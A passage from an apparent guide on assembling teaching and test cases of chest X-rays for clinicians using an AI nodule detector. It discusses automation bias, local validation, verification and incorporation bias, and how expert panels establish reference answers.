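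Cases in which the AI misses disease deserve as much space as its false alarms. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study by Taib and colleagues in which readers interpreted 60 mammograms with and without AI. Readers did worse with the AI on cancers it had missed, with a sensitivity of 39% compared with 71% without it. They did better with the AI on its false alarms, with a specificity of 39% compared with 21% without it.

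A hospital can collect the model's errors while testing it on local cases, and Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, suggest turning these cases into a teaching file. Staff who look only for disagreements between the model and the original report will miss the nodules that both overlooked, so they should also search for patients later found to have cancer. For a prostate biopsy model, *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* recommends that a laboratory's validation set include small cancers, slides with many artefacts, inflammation, harmless tissue that resembles cancer, and tumours on the border between two grades.

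The last part of the set is a random sample from local practice, the only part that shows how the model performs on the usual mix of cases. Consecutive cases work well because nobody selects them. *Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms* used the first 1,000 consecutive X-rays from outpatient and primary care referrals in each of three parts of Glasgow's health service. A teaching set needs far fewer, but the hospital can sample the same way by choosing a start date in advance and taking every eligible X-ray from then on.

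### Borderline for the model or for clinicians

The two meanings of "borderline", a score near the threshold and disagreement among clinicians, give four combinations:

| | Clinicians agree | Clinicians disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Score near 0.30 | A small nodule that every radiologist would report scores 0.31 | A faint shadow that divides radiologists scores 0.29 |
| Score far from 0.30 | A large nodule scores 0.95, or a plainly normal X-ray scores 0.02 | A faint shadow that divides radiologists scores 0.80 |

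The small nodule with a score of 0.31 is the best case for teaching the threshold. Radiologists can see that the nodule is there and that the model only just flagged it. When they are sure of what they see, a score this close to the threshold, whether above or below it, is no reason to change their minds.

When radiologists disagree about a shadow and the model scores it 0.29, the score can't resolve the disagreement. Clinicians can learn from this case to look for other evidence, such as an older X-ray or a CT scan.

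The model could help most with the shadow that scores 0.80, because radiologists are unsure about it and a high score is informative. But the shadow could also be one of the 63 high-scoring false alarms. Cases like this are worth including only if the hospital can establish the correct answer without relying on the radiologists who disagree.

A hospital can find cases that are borderline for clinicians by searching old radiology reports. *The Challenge Dataset* (Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, 2022) lists "possible", "equivocal", "borderline", "early" and "subtle" as search terms for uncertain findings. These words show only that one radiologist had doubts, so a second and third reading would help establish whether radiologists disagree about the case. The search doesn't select cases by the model's score, so a teaching set built only from doubtful reports could contain hardly any cases near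 the model's threshold.

### The Challenge Dataset method

Sanayei and colleagues designed a method for testing a model before a hospital starts to use it. The method uses a Challenge Dataset, a small set of local cases with extra "edge cases", which are unusual or difficult cases where the model might fail. They posted it as a preprint in December 2022 and don't seem to have published a later version. The method has five steps, which also work for choosing teaching cases.

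**1. Defining the model's use.** The researchers worked at Trillium Health Partners, a community health system in Ontario that takes about 40,000 chest X-rays a year. Trillium was considering a commercial model that would flag abnormal X-rays for radiologists to read first.

**2. Choosing the kinds of edge case.** The team chose six categories: a sample of ordinary X-rays, poor-quality images, critical findings, unusual findings, X-rays with a single finding, and pneumothorax with and without a chest tube. Doctors use chest tubes to treat pneumothorax, so a model can learn to recognise the tube instead of the disease.

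**3. Work out how many cases each category needs.** This depends on the sensitivity that the hospital expects and the lowest sensitivity it would accept. For a model with an expected sensitivity of 95%, the numbers are:

| Lowest acceptable sensitivity | Cases with disease needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 203 |
| 85% | 68 |
| 80% | 37 |
| 70% | 19 |
| 60% | 10 |

A teaching set of 100 cases is too small to also measure the model's accuracy. If a model's true sensitivity is 95%, a test needs 68 positive cases to have an 80% chance of showing that sensitivity is above 85%. Testing specificity in the same way takes 68 cases without disease. About half of Trillium's X-rays were abnormal, so 136 unselected X-rays would supply 68 positives. The nodule finder's hospital, where one patient in ten has a nodule, would need about 680 cases.

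**4. Collecting the cases and establishing their correct answers.** The researchers searched the hospital's reports for cases, and a radiologist confirmed the answers. They took the 250 most recent X-rays for the ordinary sample. Where reports aren't searchable, radiologists could mark suitable cases as they work. The researchers estimated that marking cases this way would have produced over 80% of their set in six months and 96% in a year.

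The fifth step is to run the model, calculate its performance in each category, and then have a radiologist review the cases it got wrong.

The final set had 410 X-rays. On the ordinary sample, the model's sensitivity was 75.2%, compared with the developer's figure of 95.9%, and its specificity was 82.9% instead of 93.4%. Sensitivity was lower still in most of the other categories:

| Category | X-rays | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
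|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sample | 250 | 75.2% | 67–82% |
| Poor quality | 40 | 80.0% | 56–94% |
| Critical findings | 40 | 52.5% | 36–69% |
| Unusual findings | 20 | 50.0% | 27–73% |
| Single finding | 20 | 50.0% | 27–73% |
| Pneumothorax with chest tube | 20 | 60.0% | 36–81% |
| Pneumothorax without chest tube | 20 | 60.0% | 36–81% |

Both sensitivity and specificity fell short on the ordinary sample, so a different threshold could not have fixed the problem. Part of the gap may be due to definitions, because the model covered ten kinds of abnormality in the lungs and the middle of the chest, while the hospital wanted it to find any abnormality. The low figure for single findings makes sense, because an X-ray with several abnormalities gives the model several chances to flag it. With only 20 cases, though, the true figure could be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters.

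The review of individual errors showed, as the percentages could not, that the commercial model missed an obvious case of pneumomediastinum, which is air trapped in the middle of the chest and can be a surgical emergency. Three models that the researchers had trained on public data missed it too. However, the commercial model caught a very small pneumothorax that two of those three missed. Both cases would be good teaching material.

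As a teaching set, the Challenge Dataset has two gaps. Apart from some poor-quality images, all its edge cases have disease, so they can show a model's misses but not its false alarms. It also has no category for cases that score near the threshold. The search included terms for uncertain findings, but the final set has no category for them. Sanayei and colleagues expect that showing radiologists a model's failures would reduce automation bias, but they didn't test this.

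### Newer methods of local validation

Testing on local cases has since become standard advice. The American College of Radiology (2026) approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence*, which calls for local testing before deployment. It recommends that practices agree beforehand on what performance they will accept, include images from different machines and of varying quality, and use the results when they train users. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations, adds that hospitals should estimate how common the disease is locally and report measures that depend on it, such as the share of flags that are correct.

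The number of cases varies widely because the tests have different purposes. A radiologist quoted in *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice* said that a Swedish hospital had reviewed between 100 and 1,000 cases before introducing its system. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes software that comes with ten benchmark exams per model. Ten exams can confirm that a newly installed model gives the expected predictions, but they provide almost no information about its accuracy on local patients.

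*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) offers an inexpensive test for community hospitals. It ran a lung nodule detector on the same 21 CT scans under five imaging conditions, including lower radiation doses and thicker slices. Reusing the scans makes the effect of those conditions easier to see, even with few cases. But the scans came from a public collection, so a hospital would still need its own cases to learn how the model performs on its patients.

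This local testing is useful for teaching mainly because it gives the hospital a stock of scored cases and errors. The Challenge Dataset is still a useful guide to how many of each kind to collect.

### How a selective set misleads

Two experiments on automation bias began by showing radiologists only correct AI output. In the first, which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, radiologists saw ten correct suggestions and then 40 more, 12 of which were wrong.

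Moderately experienced radiologists did almost as badly as inexperienced ones. Their ratings were correct 81.3% of the time when the suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging, was right, and 24.8% of the time when it was wrong. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced radiologists were biased towards it much more strongly than very experienced ones, with average bias scores of 4.0 and 1.2 respectively.

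The opening cases made the system look more accurate than it was. Its suggestions were right in all ten of them, but in only 28 of the 40 later cases (70%). If the first ten had been a random sample, a system with 70% accuracy would have got them all right only about 3% of the time, so the radiologists had sensible grounds for overestimating it.

The second experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), used a real product that looks for aneurysms, or bulges, in the brain's arteries. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. Half of the scans had at least one false alarm. Before the first session, the researchers showed the radiologists five verified aneurysms that the software had found, partly to "cultivate trust in the tool's accuracy".

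False alarms mainly affected the three inexperienced readers. They rated the artery as certainly free of an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only seven of 30 when the software had wrongly marked it. Their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from nine to 21 with the software. The three very experienced readers gave the "certainly free" rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the software. Across all nine readers, the software raised sensitivity from 88% to 97% and left specificity at 79%, so it did more good than harm on these scans.

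The five sample cases didn't reflect routine use. Kim and colleagues assume that about 2% of people have an aneurysm, and that software of this kind has a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%. At those rates, only about one flagged patient in ten would have an aneurysm, whereas all five samples showed real aneurysms. The samples also didn't include a missed aneurysm. Many of the readers assumed that the vendor had tuned the software for high sensitivity and worried little about what it might miss. The 20 scans didn't test whether they were right to worry so little.

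Neither experiment can show how much of the bias came from the opening cases. In both, every radiologist saw the same kind of introduction, leaving no comparison group. Kim and colleagues could measure the effect of the software because each radiologist also read without it, but they couldn't isolate the effect of the five samples, since the radiologists might have followed wrong advice anyway. The mammography figures are also a poor guide to the size of the problem in practice. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the AI was simulated, its error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient was at stake.

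To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign radiologists to either an introduction showing only cases the model gets right or one with a realistic share of errors, then give both groups the same test cases. Hospitals don't need to wait for the answer to include some errors, because doing so takes little extra work and leaving them out gives clinicians a false picture of the model, whether or not it changes their decisions.

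### A worked teaching set

A set of cases can also make the model look worse than it is. Researchers often add cases of disease to a test set. In *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, 12% of the training X-rays were abnormal, but the researchers raised the share to 50% in the test set, partly to estimate sensitivity more precisely. Adding the borderline cases and model errors that a teaching set needs can distort the model's apparent performance just as much.

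Suppose the hospital with the nodule finder puts together 100 teaching cases from the ingredients above:

| Group | X-rays | With a nodule | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the threshold | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Just below the threshold | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Clear cases, half flagged | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Known kinds of error | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Random local sample | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| Total | 100 | 23 | 68 |

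The model is right in 68 of these cases, although it is right in 90 out of 100 in practice. Other measures change too:

| Measure | Teaching set | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays with a nodule | 23% | 10% |
| X-rays flagged | 41% | 18% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 90% |
| Specificity | 68% | 90% |
| Chance of a nodule after a flag | 39% | 50% |
| Chance of a nodule without a flag | 12% | 1% |

The difference in the last row could do the most harm. A radiologist who assumed the set was typical would expect a nodule in one in eight unflagged X-rays, when the real figure is about one in 80. She might order CT scans for patients who don't need them, or stop paying attention to the model.

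The hospital should therefore give clinicians both figures before they start. It could write something like this:

> We chose many of these 100 X-rays because they are difficult for the model, which is right on 68 of them. Among our outpatients, it is right on about 90 of every 100 X-rays, and only about 1 in 80 of the X-rays it doesn't flag has a nodule.

Clinicians may forget a number they read once, so the feedback on each case can repeat it. After a radiologist answers, the screen could show which group the X-ray came from and how common such cases are, for example "Just above the threshold: about 3 in every 100 of our X-rays." It should not show this beforehand, because the label "known kind of error" would give the answer away.

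It also makes sense to keep the 30 random X-rays together and show them last, so that clinicians finish with something close to normal work. With so few cases, a model that is right 90% of the time would usually get between 24 and 30 right, so clinicians should still rely on the accuracy figure from the much larger local validation.

### A separate test set

The hospital also needs cases to test what clinicians have learned. It can't reuse the teaching cases, because a radiologist who remembers that a particular X-ray had a nodule would answer correctly without having learned anything about the model.

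The simplest approach is to collect 160 cases at the start and divide them at random within each group, with 100 for teaching and 60 for testing. The test set would have the same proportions as before, with 12 X-rays just above the threshold, 12 just below it, 12 clear cases, six known errors and 18 from the random sample. The model would be right in about 41 of the 60, or 68%, so it would seem about as accurate in the test as in the practice sessions.

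A few rules keep the sets apart:

- All X-rays from one patient go into the same set, since two X-rays of the same chest can look almost identical.
- Matched pairs stay together.
- Nobody uses a test case in a briefing or discusses it at a department meeting.
- Clinicians don't get test cases that they reported themselves in recent months.
- Clinicians don't see the correct answers after the test, so that the hospital can use the cases again.

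The test set should have new examples of the errors in the teaching set. If clinicians have practised on a nodule behind the heart, the test should include one from another patient. It could also include a nodule hidden behind the diaphragm, to see whether they understand the general problem of nodules hidden by other organs. This is worth checking because one of the online workers studied by Bansal and colleagues learned to distrust small red circles but still lost money on small blue ones.

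The teaching and test sets both depend on the model version and threshold in the hospital's record. After a model update, an X-ray that used to score 0.31 might score 0.27, and two paired X-rays that used to fall on opposite sides of the threshold might fall on the same side. The hospital would then have to rescore and regroup every case, but it could still use the same X-rays and correct answers.

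## Establishing the correct answer for each case

A radiologist who practises on X-rays labelled with wrong answers will learn the wrong things about the model, so the hospital needs a reliable answer for each of its 160 X-rays from a source other than the model. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) point out in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* that most conditions have no single error-free test. In practice, a hospital will have a CT scan for some patients, a few years of follow-up for others, and only radiologists' opinions for the rest.

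### Deciding what the answer describes

Whether a patient has a nodule is a different question from whether the X-ray shows one, because a CT scan can reveal a 4 mm nodule that nobody could have seen on the X-ray. Clinicians need to know about such nodules to understand what an unflagged X-ray rules out, but counting them as misses would be unfair when judging how well the model reads X-rays.

*Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) covers 940 patients who had both an X-ray and a CT scan. Radiologists first used the CT to establish which abnormalities each patient had, then decided whether each one was visible on the X-ray. They treated nodules smaller than 6 mm as invisible. The product's sensitivity for the remaining nodules was 77%. The paper cites an earlier study in which another product looked less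 accurate when researchers counted every abnormality the CT showed.

Whether small, harmless nodules count as positive also matters. In *Nonradiology Health Care Professionals Significantly Benefit From AI Assistance*, AI raised radiology residents' sensitivity by 33% when every nodule counted, but by 1% when the only nodules counted were those that senior radiologists would have sent for CT. The hospital should therefore write down its definition of a positive case before anyone labels one, and record separately whether the patient had a nodule and whether the X-ray showed it.

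### Tissue, time and better scans

A biopsy gives the most direct evidence of what a nodule is. But it is invasive, so doctors do one only when they already suspect something serious, and the needle can miss its target. Pathologists also disagree about what the tissue shows. In *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, six skin pathologists reviewed 73 growths to decide whether each was a skin cancer or a common wart. They all agreed on 43 and split evenly on five. For another four, most of the pathologists favoured a wart although the original diagnosis was cancer.

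Follow-up adds no cost if the X-rays are old enough. If a patient has had no lung cancer in the two years since an X-ray, the X-ray probably didn't show any. Follow-up is much less useful for harmless nodules, which may never cause symptoms. The length of follow-up is a compromise, because a short period misses slow-growing cancers and a long one includes cancers that started after the X-ray. For example, Kelly and colleagues counted breast cancers found up to 39 months after the mammogram.

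Patients can also move away or go to another hospital, so having no diagnosis in local records is weak evidence that a patient doesn't have the disease. A cancer registry helps, but researchers don't always use one. Of the 13 studies reviewed in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, only seven linked women with negative screens to a registry. The other six counted only cancers that screening had detected.

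For lung nodules, the most practical reference standard is a CT scan. The hospital can't justify scanning people just to build a teaching set, so it has to use scans that patients have already had. The CT and the X-ray should be taken close together. Basar and colleagues allowed up to 14 days between them for nodules and two days for findings that change quickly, such as pneumothorax. Patients who have a CT are sicker than average. In that study, 47% had at least one abnormality visible on the X-ray, and the share with a visible nodule ranged from 4.0% at one hospital to 18.8% at another.

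### The original report

The easiest reference standard to obtain is the report that a radiologist wrote at the time. It exists for every X-ray, and its author may have known about symptoms or older images that a later panel won't see. But it is usually one person's opinion, and using it can count a model's correct findings as errors. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, radiologists in a lung screening trial had missed eight of 65 nodules or masses on chest X-rays, and the AI found seven of those eight. Using the trial's readings as the correct answers would have counted those seven findings as false alarms.

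Clinicians' routine decisions can be fairly accurate overall and still miss a noticeable share of disease. *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system* compared eye clinicians' routine decisions about whether a retinal disease was active with the verdict of two senior graders who had the patients' full records. The clinicians' decisions had a sensitivity of 86.2% and a specificity of 98.3%.

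Checking some of the reports can reduce the risk, but with only 160 cases, many chosen because they are difficult, the hospital should check them all. *Cross-validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture classification and localization* took its answers from the original reports, sent doubtful cases to an expert, and had a specialist review a random 10% of all the labels. That approach is reasonable for thousands of cases used to measure a model's overall accuracy.

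### When only suspicious cases get the best test

Doctors order CT scans mainly for patients whose X-rays worry them. A hospital that tests the model only on patients who had a CT will therefore misjudge how well it performs, an error called verification bias.

Take 1,000 patients of whom 100 have a nodule. The invented nodule finder flags 90 of those 100, along with 90 healthy patients. Suppose every flagged patient has a CT, but only one in ten of the 820 unflagged patients does. Those 82 scans would find about one of the ten missed nodules. The model's apparent accuracy then depends on what the hospital does with the patients who had no CT:

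| Patients included | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, if everyone had a CT | 90% | 90% |
| Only those with a CT | 99% | 47% |
| All 1,000, counting those without a CT as healthy | 99% | 90% |

Leaving out the unscanned patients hides nine missed nodules and removes most of the healthy patients whom the model correctly left unflagged. Counting the unscanned patients as healthy corrects the specificity but still hides the missed nodules.

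Using a weaker test for patients who seem healthy causes a similar problem. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung's arteries. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had an angiogram, the reference test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on follow-up.

A staff shortage can have the same effect. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* tested a pulmonary embolism product on 5,042 CT scans at a London hospital trust. Radiologists reviewed the 93 scans it flagged and a random 107 it didn't. For one analysis, the researchers assumed the other 4,842 were free of clots. Even if the 107 had contained no missed clots, the true rate of missed clots among unflagged scans could have been nearly 3%, or about 130 in the scans nobody reviewed.

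If doctors chose unflagged patients for CT at random, the hospital could correct the figures by counting each chosen patient ten times. The one missed nodule would then count as ten, and the estimated sensitivity would return to 90%. But by chance, the CT group could easily include none of the ten missed nodules, or two of them, and the estimate would then be 100% or 82%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* tested the standard corrections in simulations and found them inadequate when there are few false negatives. In practice, doctors also don't choose at random. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing* describes this problem for thyroid nodules, where tissue results exist mostly for nodules that surgeons removed.

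The hospital should therefore choose its teaching cases first and then find the best available answer for each. If it kept only the X-rays that also have a CT, the share of cases just above the threshold that have a nodule would probably be well over 13%, and clinicians would learn to trust those flags too much.

### Keeping the model out of the answer

If the model's output influences the correct answers, the model is partly scored against itself. A commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticises a study for taking the median of the radiologists' and the AI's interpretations as the correct answer. Where the radiologists were evenly split, the AI's interpretation could determine the answer used to score it.

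A more common shortcut is to review only the cases where the model and the original report disagree. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* did this for pulmonary embolism, so a clot that both missed counted as a correct negative. Suppose the original reports missed four of the ten nodules that the nodule finder missed. A review of disagreements would find only the other six, and the model's sensitivity would appear to be 90/96, or 94%.

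The reviewers of the disputed embolism cases could also see the AI's output. Radiologists on a panel are as prone to automation bias as any others, and if they favour the model's answer on difficult cases, clinicians will conclude from the teaching set that the model is good at difficult cases.

Researchers call this incorporation bias, and the usual remedy is to hide the result from the expert panel. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of tests for an ear condition, withheld almost all the results of the tests being evaluated from its panel. But hiding the model's score may not be enough if the panel can guess it. A radiologist who receives only X-rays from the "known kinds of error" group will soon realise that the model got them wrong, so the hospital should mix all 160 X-rays in random order and leave out the group names.

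Panel members will know the answers, so they can't take the test themselves. A small department may have to borrow radiologists from another hospital.

### How a panel reaches an answer

For many borderline cases, the only available reference standard is a panel of experts. Panels vary a good deal in size. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* looked at 167 datasets used to test eye-image software. One person had labelled the images in 17% of them, two people in 26% and three or more in 25%. The studies didn't give a number for the rest.

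Each expert first labels every case alone, using the same written definition. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* is a good example. Five experienced emergency physicians read each heart tracing without seeing the AI's output or the patient's outcome, and recorded their findings on a standard form. An answer counted as correct if at least three of them chose it. A cardiologist decided the cases without a majority and also checked a random sample of the cases the majority had called negative, which gives some chance of catching findings that most of the panel missed.

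Having a senior expert settle disagreements is quick, but the expert's decision is less independent if they have already seen the other labels. In *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification*, a senior expert saw three colleagues' labels before deciding and gave the same answer as the majority in all 115 treated cases, including 45 on which one colleague had disagreed. The expert's answers may all have been correct, but their agreement with the majority doesn't prove that they were.

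Alternatively, the experts can discuss each disagreement until they settle it. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared discussion with a majority vote. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs for diabetic eye disease, first alone and then together. After discussion, they agreed that 210 photographs showed at least moderate disease. Individually, they had caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of these. Their majority vote had caught 88.1%, missing 25.

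The method of establishing the correct answers also affected the software's measured performance. Google's older model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.952 when the answers came from the majority vote and 0.942 when they came from the discussion. Its newer model scored 0.986 with both methods, so the measured improvement was 0.034 with the majority vote and 0.044 with the discussion.

The discussions took a lot of time, and the specialists said they had been more precise than they would be in everyday practice. The same three people produced the votes and the final answers, so the study couldn't show whether another panel would have reached the same conclusions.

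Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, gave 1,100 chest X-rays to two separate panels. Three radiologists from each panel labelled each X-ray independently. They then took turns commenting on disputed cases through a website, without knowing who the others were, so that a senior or forceful colleague couldn't dominate. Two rounds of comments resolved 88% of the disagreements within the panels.

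The table shows how well the two panels agreed, on a scale where 0 means no reliability and 1 means perfect agreement. "Any of three" means a finding counted as present if at least one panel member reported it.

| Finding | Single radiologists | Majority of three | Any of three | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
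| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Fractures are hard to spot but easy to recognise once pointed out, so discussion helped, as did accepting a report from any one radiologist. Agreement on nodules was the lowest of the six findings among single radiologists and after discussion, and the second lowest, after fluid in the lungs, by majority vote. Radiologists overlook nodules and also disagree about whether a faint spot is real and what it is. Discussion slightly reduced agreement on nodules, partly because one panel often answered "possible", which the researchers counted as present. Duggan and colleagues suggest a majority vote for nodules but warn that finding the correct answer may require another kind of scan.

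A hospital can check its panel by sending a small sample of cases to a second one, as the Eustachian tube researchers did with 20 patients. If the two panels disagree on many of the X-rays, more discussion within the first panel won't make its answers trustworthy.

### Giving better experts more weight

A majority vote treats all experts as equally good. Suppose expert A is right 90% of the time, both on X-rays with nodules and on those without, while B and C are right 60% of the time. If A reports a nodule and the other two don't, the majority answer is "no nodule".

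Likelihood ratios give a different result. A's report multiplies the odds of a nodule by 0.90/0.10, or 9. B's and C's answers each multiply them by 0.40/0.60, or two-thirds. Together, the three answers multiply the odds by 4. If half of the X-rays in the set have a nodule, this one has an 80% chance of having one. If one in ten does, the chance is 31%.

The difficulty is that nobody knows at the start how accurate each expert is. Dawid and Skene published a solution in 1979:

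1. Take the majority vote as a provisional answer for each case.
2. Use those answers to estimate how often each expert misses disease and how often each raises a false alarm.
3. Use the estimates to calculate the probability of disease in each case, as above.
4. Estimate the experts' error rates again from these probabilities, and repeat until the figures stop changing.

The method needs only the labels, but it needs many of them. The teaching set has only 23 nodules, which is too few to estimate each radiologist's sensitivity precisely. The method also assumes that the experts make their mistakes independently. If B and C trained together and overlook the same kind of nodule, the calculation will treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy and give less weight to A, who was right. For 160 cases and three radiologists, a vote followed by discussion is simpler and probably no worse.

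### Why borderline cases have the least reliable answers

If three experts judge a case independently and each has a probability p of being right, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

where the first term is the chance that all three are right and the second is the chance that exactly two are. The table gives the result for panels of three and five.

| Each expert is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
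|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% |

Panels help most when the experts are good. If each expert is right 80% of the time, a panel of three halves the error rate. At 60%, a panel of three barely helps, and the hospital would need about 40 experts to reach 90% accuracy. If a case is so misleading that most experts get it wrong, a larger panel is more likely than a smaller one to give the wrong answer.

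Under these assumptions, the majority in a two-to-one vote is right only as often as a single expert would be, because the dissenting vote cancels out one of the other two. A unanimous vote is more reliable but not conclusive. When each expert is right 60% of the time, three who agree are right 77% of the time.

Real experts also share errors, because they look at the same image and have had similar training. Suppose that in half of all cases something in the image leads all three experts to the same conclusion, right or wrong, and that they judge independently in the other half. If each expert is right 80% of the time, the majority is then correct in 85% of cases, compared with 90% if they always judged independently. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is correct in 62% of cases instead of 65%, and a unanimous vote is right only 64% of the time.

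*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* shows that people and models can share errors too. Dermatologists did badly on skin images that were difficult for neural networks. The researchers could trace the source of the correct answer for 254 of these images, and it was a tissue diagnosis for 245, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain the result. A panel may therefore be least reliable on the images that the model gets wrong.

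Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, used 500 chest X-rays to test the effect of disagreement among radiologists. Five radiologists had labelled each X-ray, and the majority label counted as the correct answer. Three other radiologists matched that answer about 95% of the time when the five had been unanimous, but only 63% when they had split three to two.

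Disputed answers can also hide a weak model. In one task, three radiologists and an early version of Google's Gemini 3 had to say whether an X-ray showed a medical device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. On the 345 X-rays with unanimous answers, the radiologists were right 98% of the time and the model 72%. On the 50 with a three-to-two split, the radiologists were right 67% of the time and the model 62%. A hospital that looked only at the disputed cases would think the model was almost as good as its radiologists.

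Many X-rays score near the 0.30 threshold because the spot is faint. Radiologists find those X-rays hard too, so the answer may be unreliable, though a score near the threshold doesn't by itself make it so.

Such errors would badly distort the teaching set. Of the 20 X-rays just above the threshold, three have a nodule. If radiologists were right 60% of the time on all 20, a panel of three would identify about two of the three nodules and would also report nodules on about six of the 17 X-rays without one. Clinicians would then be told that eight of the 20 flagged X-rays show a nodule, and would conclude that a flag near the threshold is right 40% of the time, when the true figure is 15%. Even if radiologists were right 80% of the time, the panel would report between four and five nodules. When disease is rare, most X-rays have no nodule, so a panel has many more chances to report a false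 nodule than to miss a real one.

### What to do with uncertain answers

The hospital could keep only cases with a biopsy, a CT scan or long follow-up. This would give clinicians trustworthy feedback, but for the reasons above, the set would over-represent patients whose condition had already raised concern.

The hospital could also drop the cases on which the panel disagrees. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* similarly excluded cases that three senior radiologists couldn't settle, so its results apply only to clear cases. In a teaching set, this would remove the cases most worth teaching. If each of three panel members is right 95% of the time on easy cases and 60% of the time on hard ones, the panel will split on 14% of the easy cases and 72% of the hard ones. About a quarter of the hard cases that remained would still have the wrong answer.

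Another approach is to show the spread of opinion. *The problem with the 'truth'*, a paper on diagnosing endometriosis, proposes recording the distribution of experts' opinions instead of forcing a consensus. After a radiologist has answered, the screen could show "Three of five radiologists reported a nodule here. There was no CT." This is honest about the uncertainty and teaches her that a colleague could reasonably disagree. But it doesn't tell her whether she was right. It is also imprecise, because if three out of five report a nodule, the share among all radiologists could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

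Forcing a single answer for each case introduces measurable error. Stutz et al. (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, studied a method that gives a list of possible skin conditions instead of one. They aimed for the list to include the experts' diagnosis 72% of the time. When they tuned the method using only the diagnosis with the most votes, it fell short of that target by 10% on average.

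The third approach keeps the uncertain cases and includes their uncertainty in the results. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) applied it to photographs of skin conditions. Dermatologists had given each photograph a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and earlier researchers had merged these lists into one correct answer. Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model to generate 1,000 sets of answers, each plausible given the dermatologists' lists. They then scored the AI against each set, which gave a range of results instead of a single figure.

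For one photograph, the six dermatologists' lists pointed mainly to two conditions, a harmless growth of blood vessels and melanoma. One AI model's top three diagnoses included the harmless growth but not melanoma, and another's included both. With a single correct answer, the first model would have been either right or wrong. Under the new method, the first model's top three contained the correct answer in 70% of the plausible versions, and the second model's did in all of them.

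The correct answer was significantly uncertain for at least a quarter of the photographs, and an AI model's measured accuracy could vary by up to 4% depending on which set of plausible answers it was scored against. Two dermatologists who reviewed some of the most uncertain cases attributed most of the disagreement to missing information, such as an inconclusive photograph, and only a little to mistakes. Using more or better experts can reduce mistakes but can't supply information missing from the image.

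Researchers using this method have to decide how far to trust the experts, which is a weakness because they can't settle it from the data. The results also depend on the statistical model. With a different one, the first AI model's score on that photograph fell from 70% to 52%. Having 1,000 sets of answers is also of little use to a clinician at a practice screen. The method is more useful for judging results across many cases, where ignoring doubt about the correct answers can be unfair. If the answers to the 24 test X-rays near the threshold are right 65% of the time, and all the others are correct, a radiologist who judged every X-ray perfectly would score only about 52 out of 60.

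The hospital should keep disputed cases for teaching the threshold. A disputed X-ray that scores 0.29 can still show clinicians where the threshold lies, even if nobody knows whether the patient had a nodule, because the hospital doesn't need a panel to know whether the model flagged it. But the hospital can't tell clinicians whether the model was right about that X-ray. It should give such feedback only on cases with strong evidence, and show the spread of opinion for the rest. In the test, it should report results on disputed cases separately, much as Elangovan and colleagues recommend for evaluating models.

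### What to record for every case

The record should state how each answer was established, so that others can judge how far to trust it. An entry that says only "nodule: yes" could be based on a CT or on the agreement of two radiologists out of three. The record should also state why the patient had a CT or biopsy, since this can help reveal verification bias. The model's score should go in a separate file, so that a later reviewer can check the answer without seeing the score.

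Here are two invented entries:

| Item | X-ray 14 | X-ray 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Nodule of 6 mm or more | Nodule of 6 mm or more |
| Did the patient have a nodule? | Yes | Unknown |
| Could radiologists see one on the X-ray? | Yes, 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
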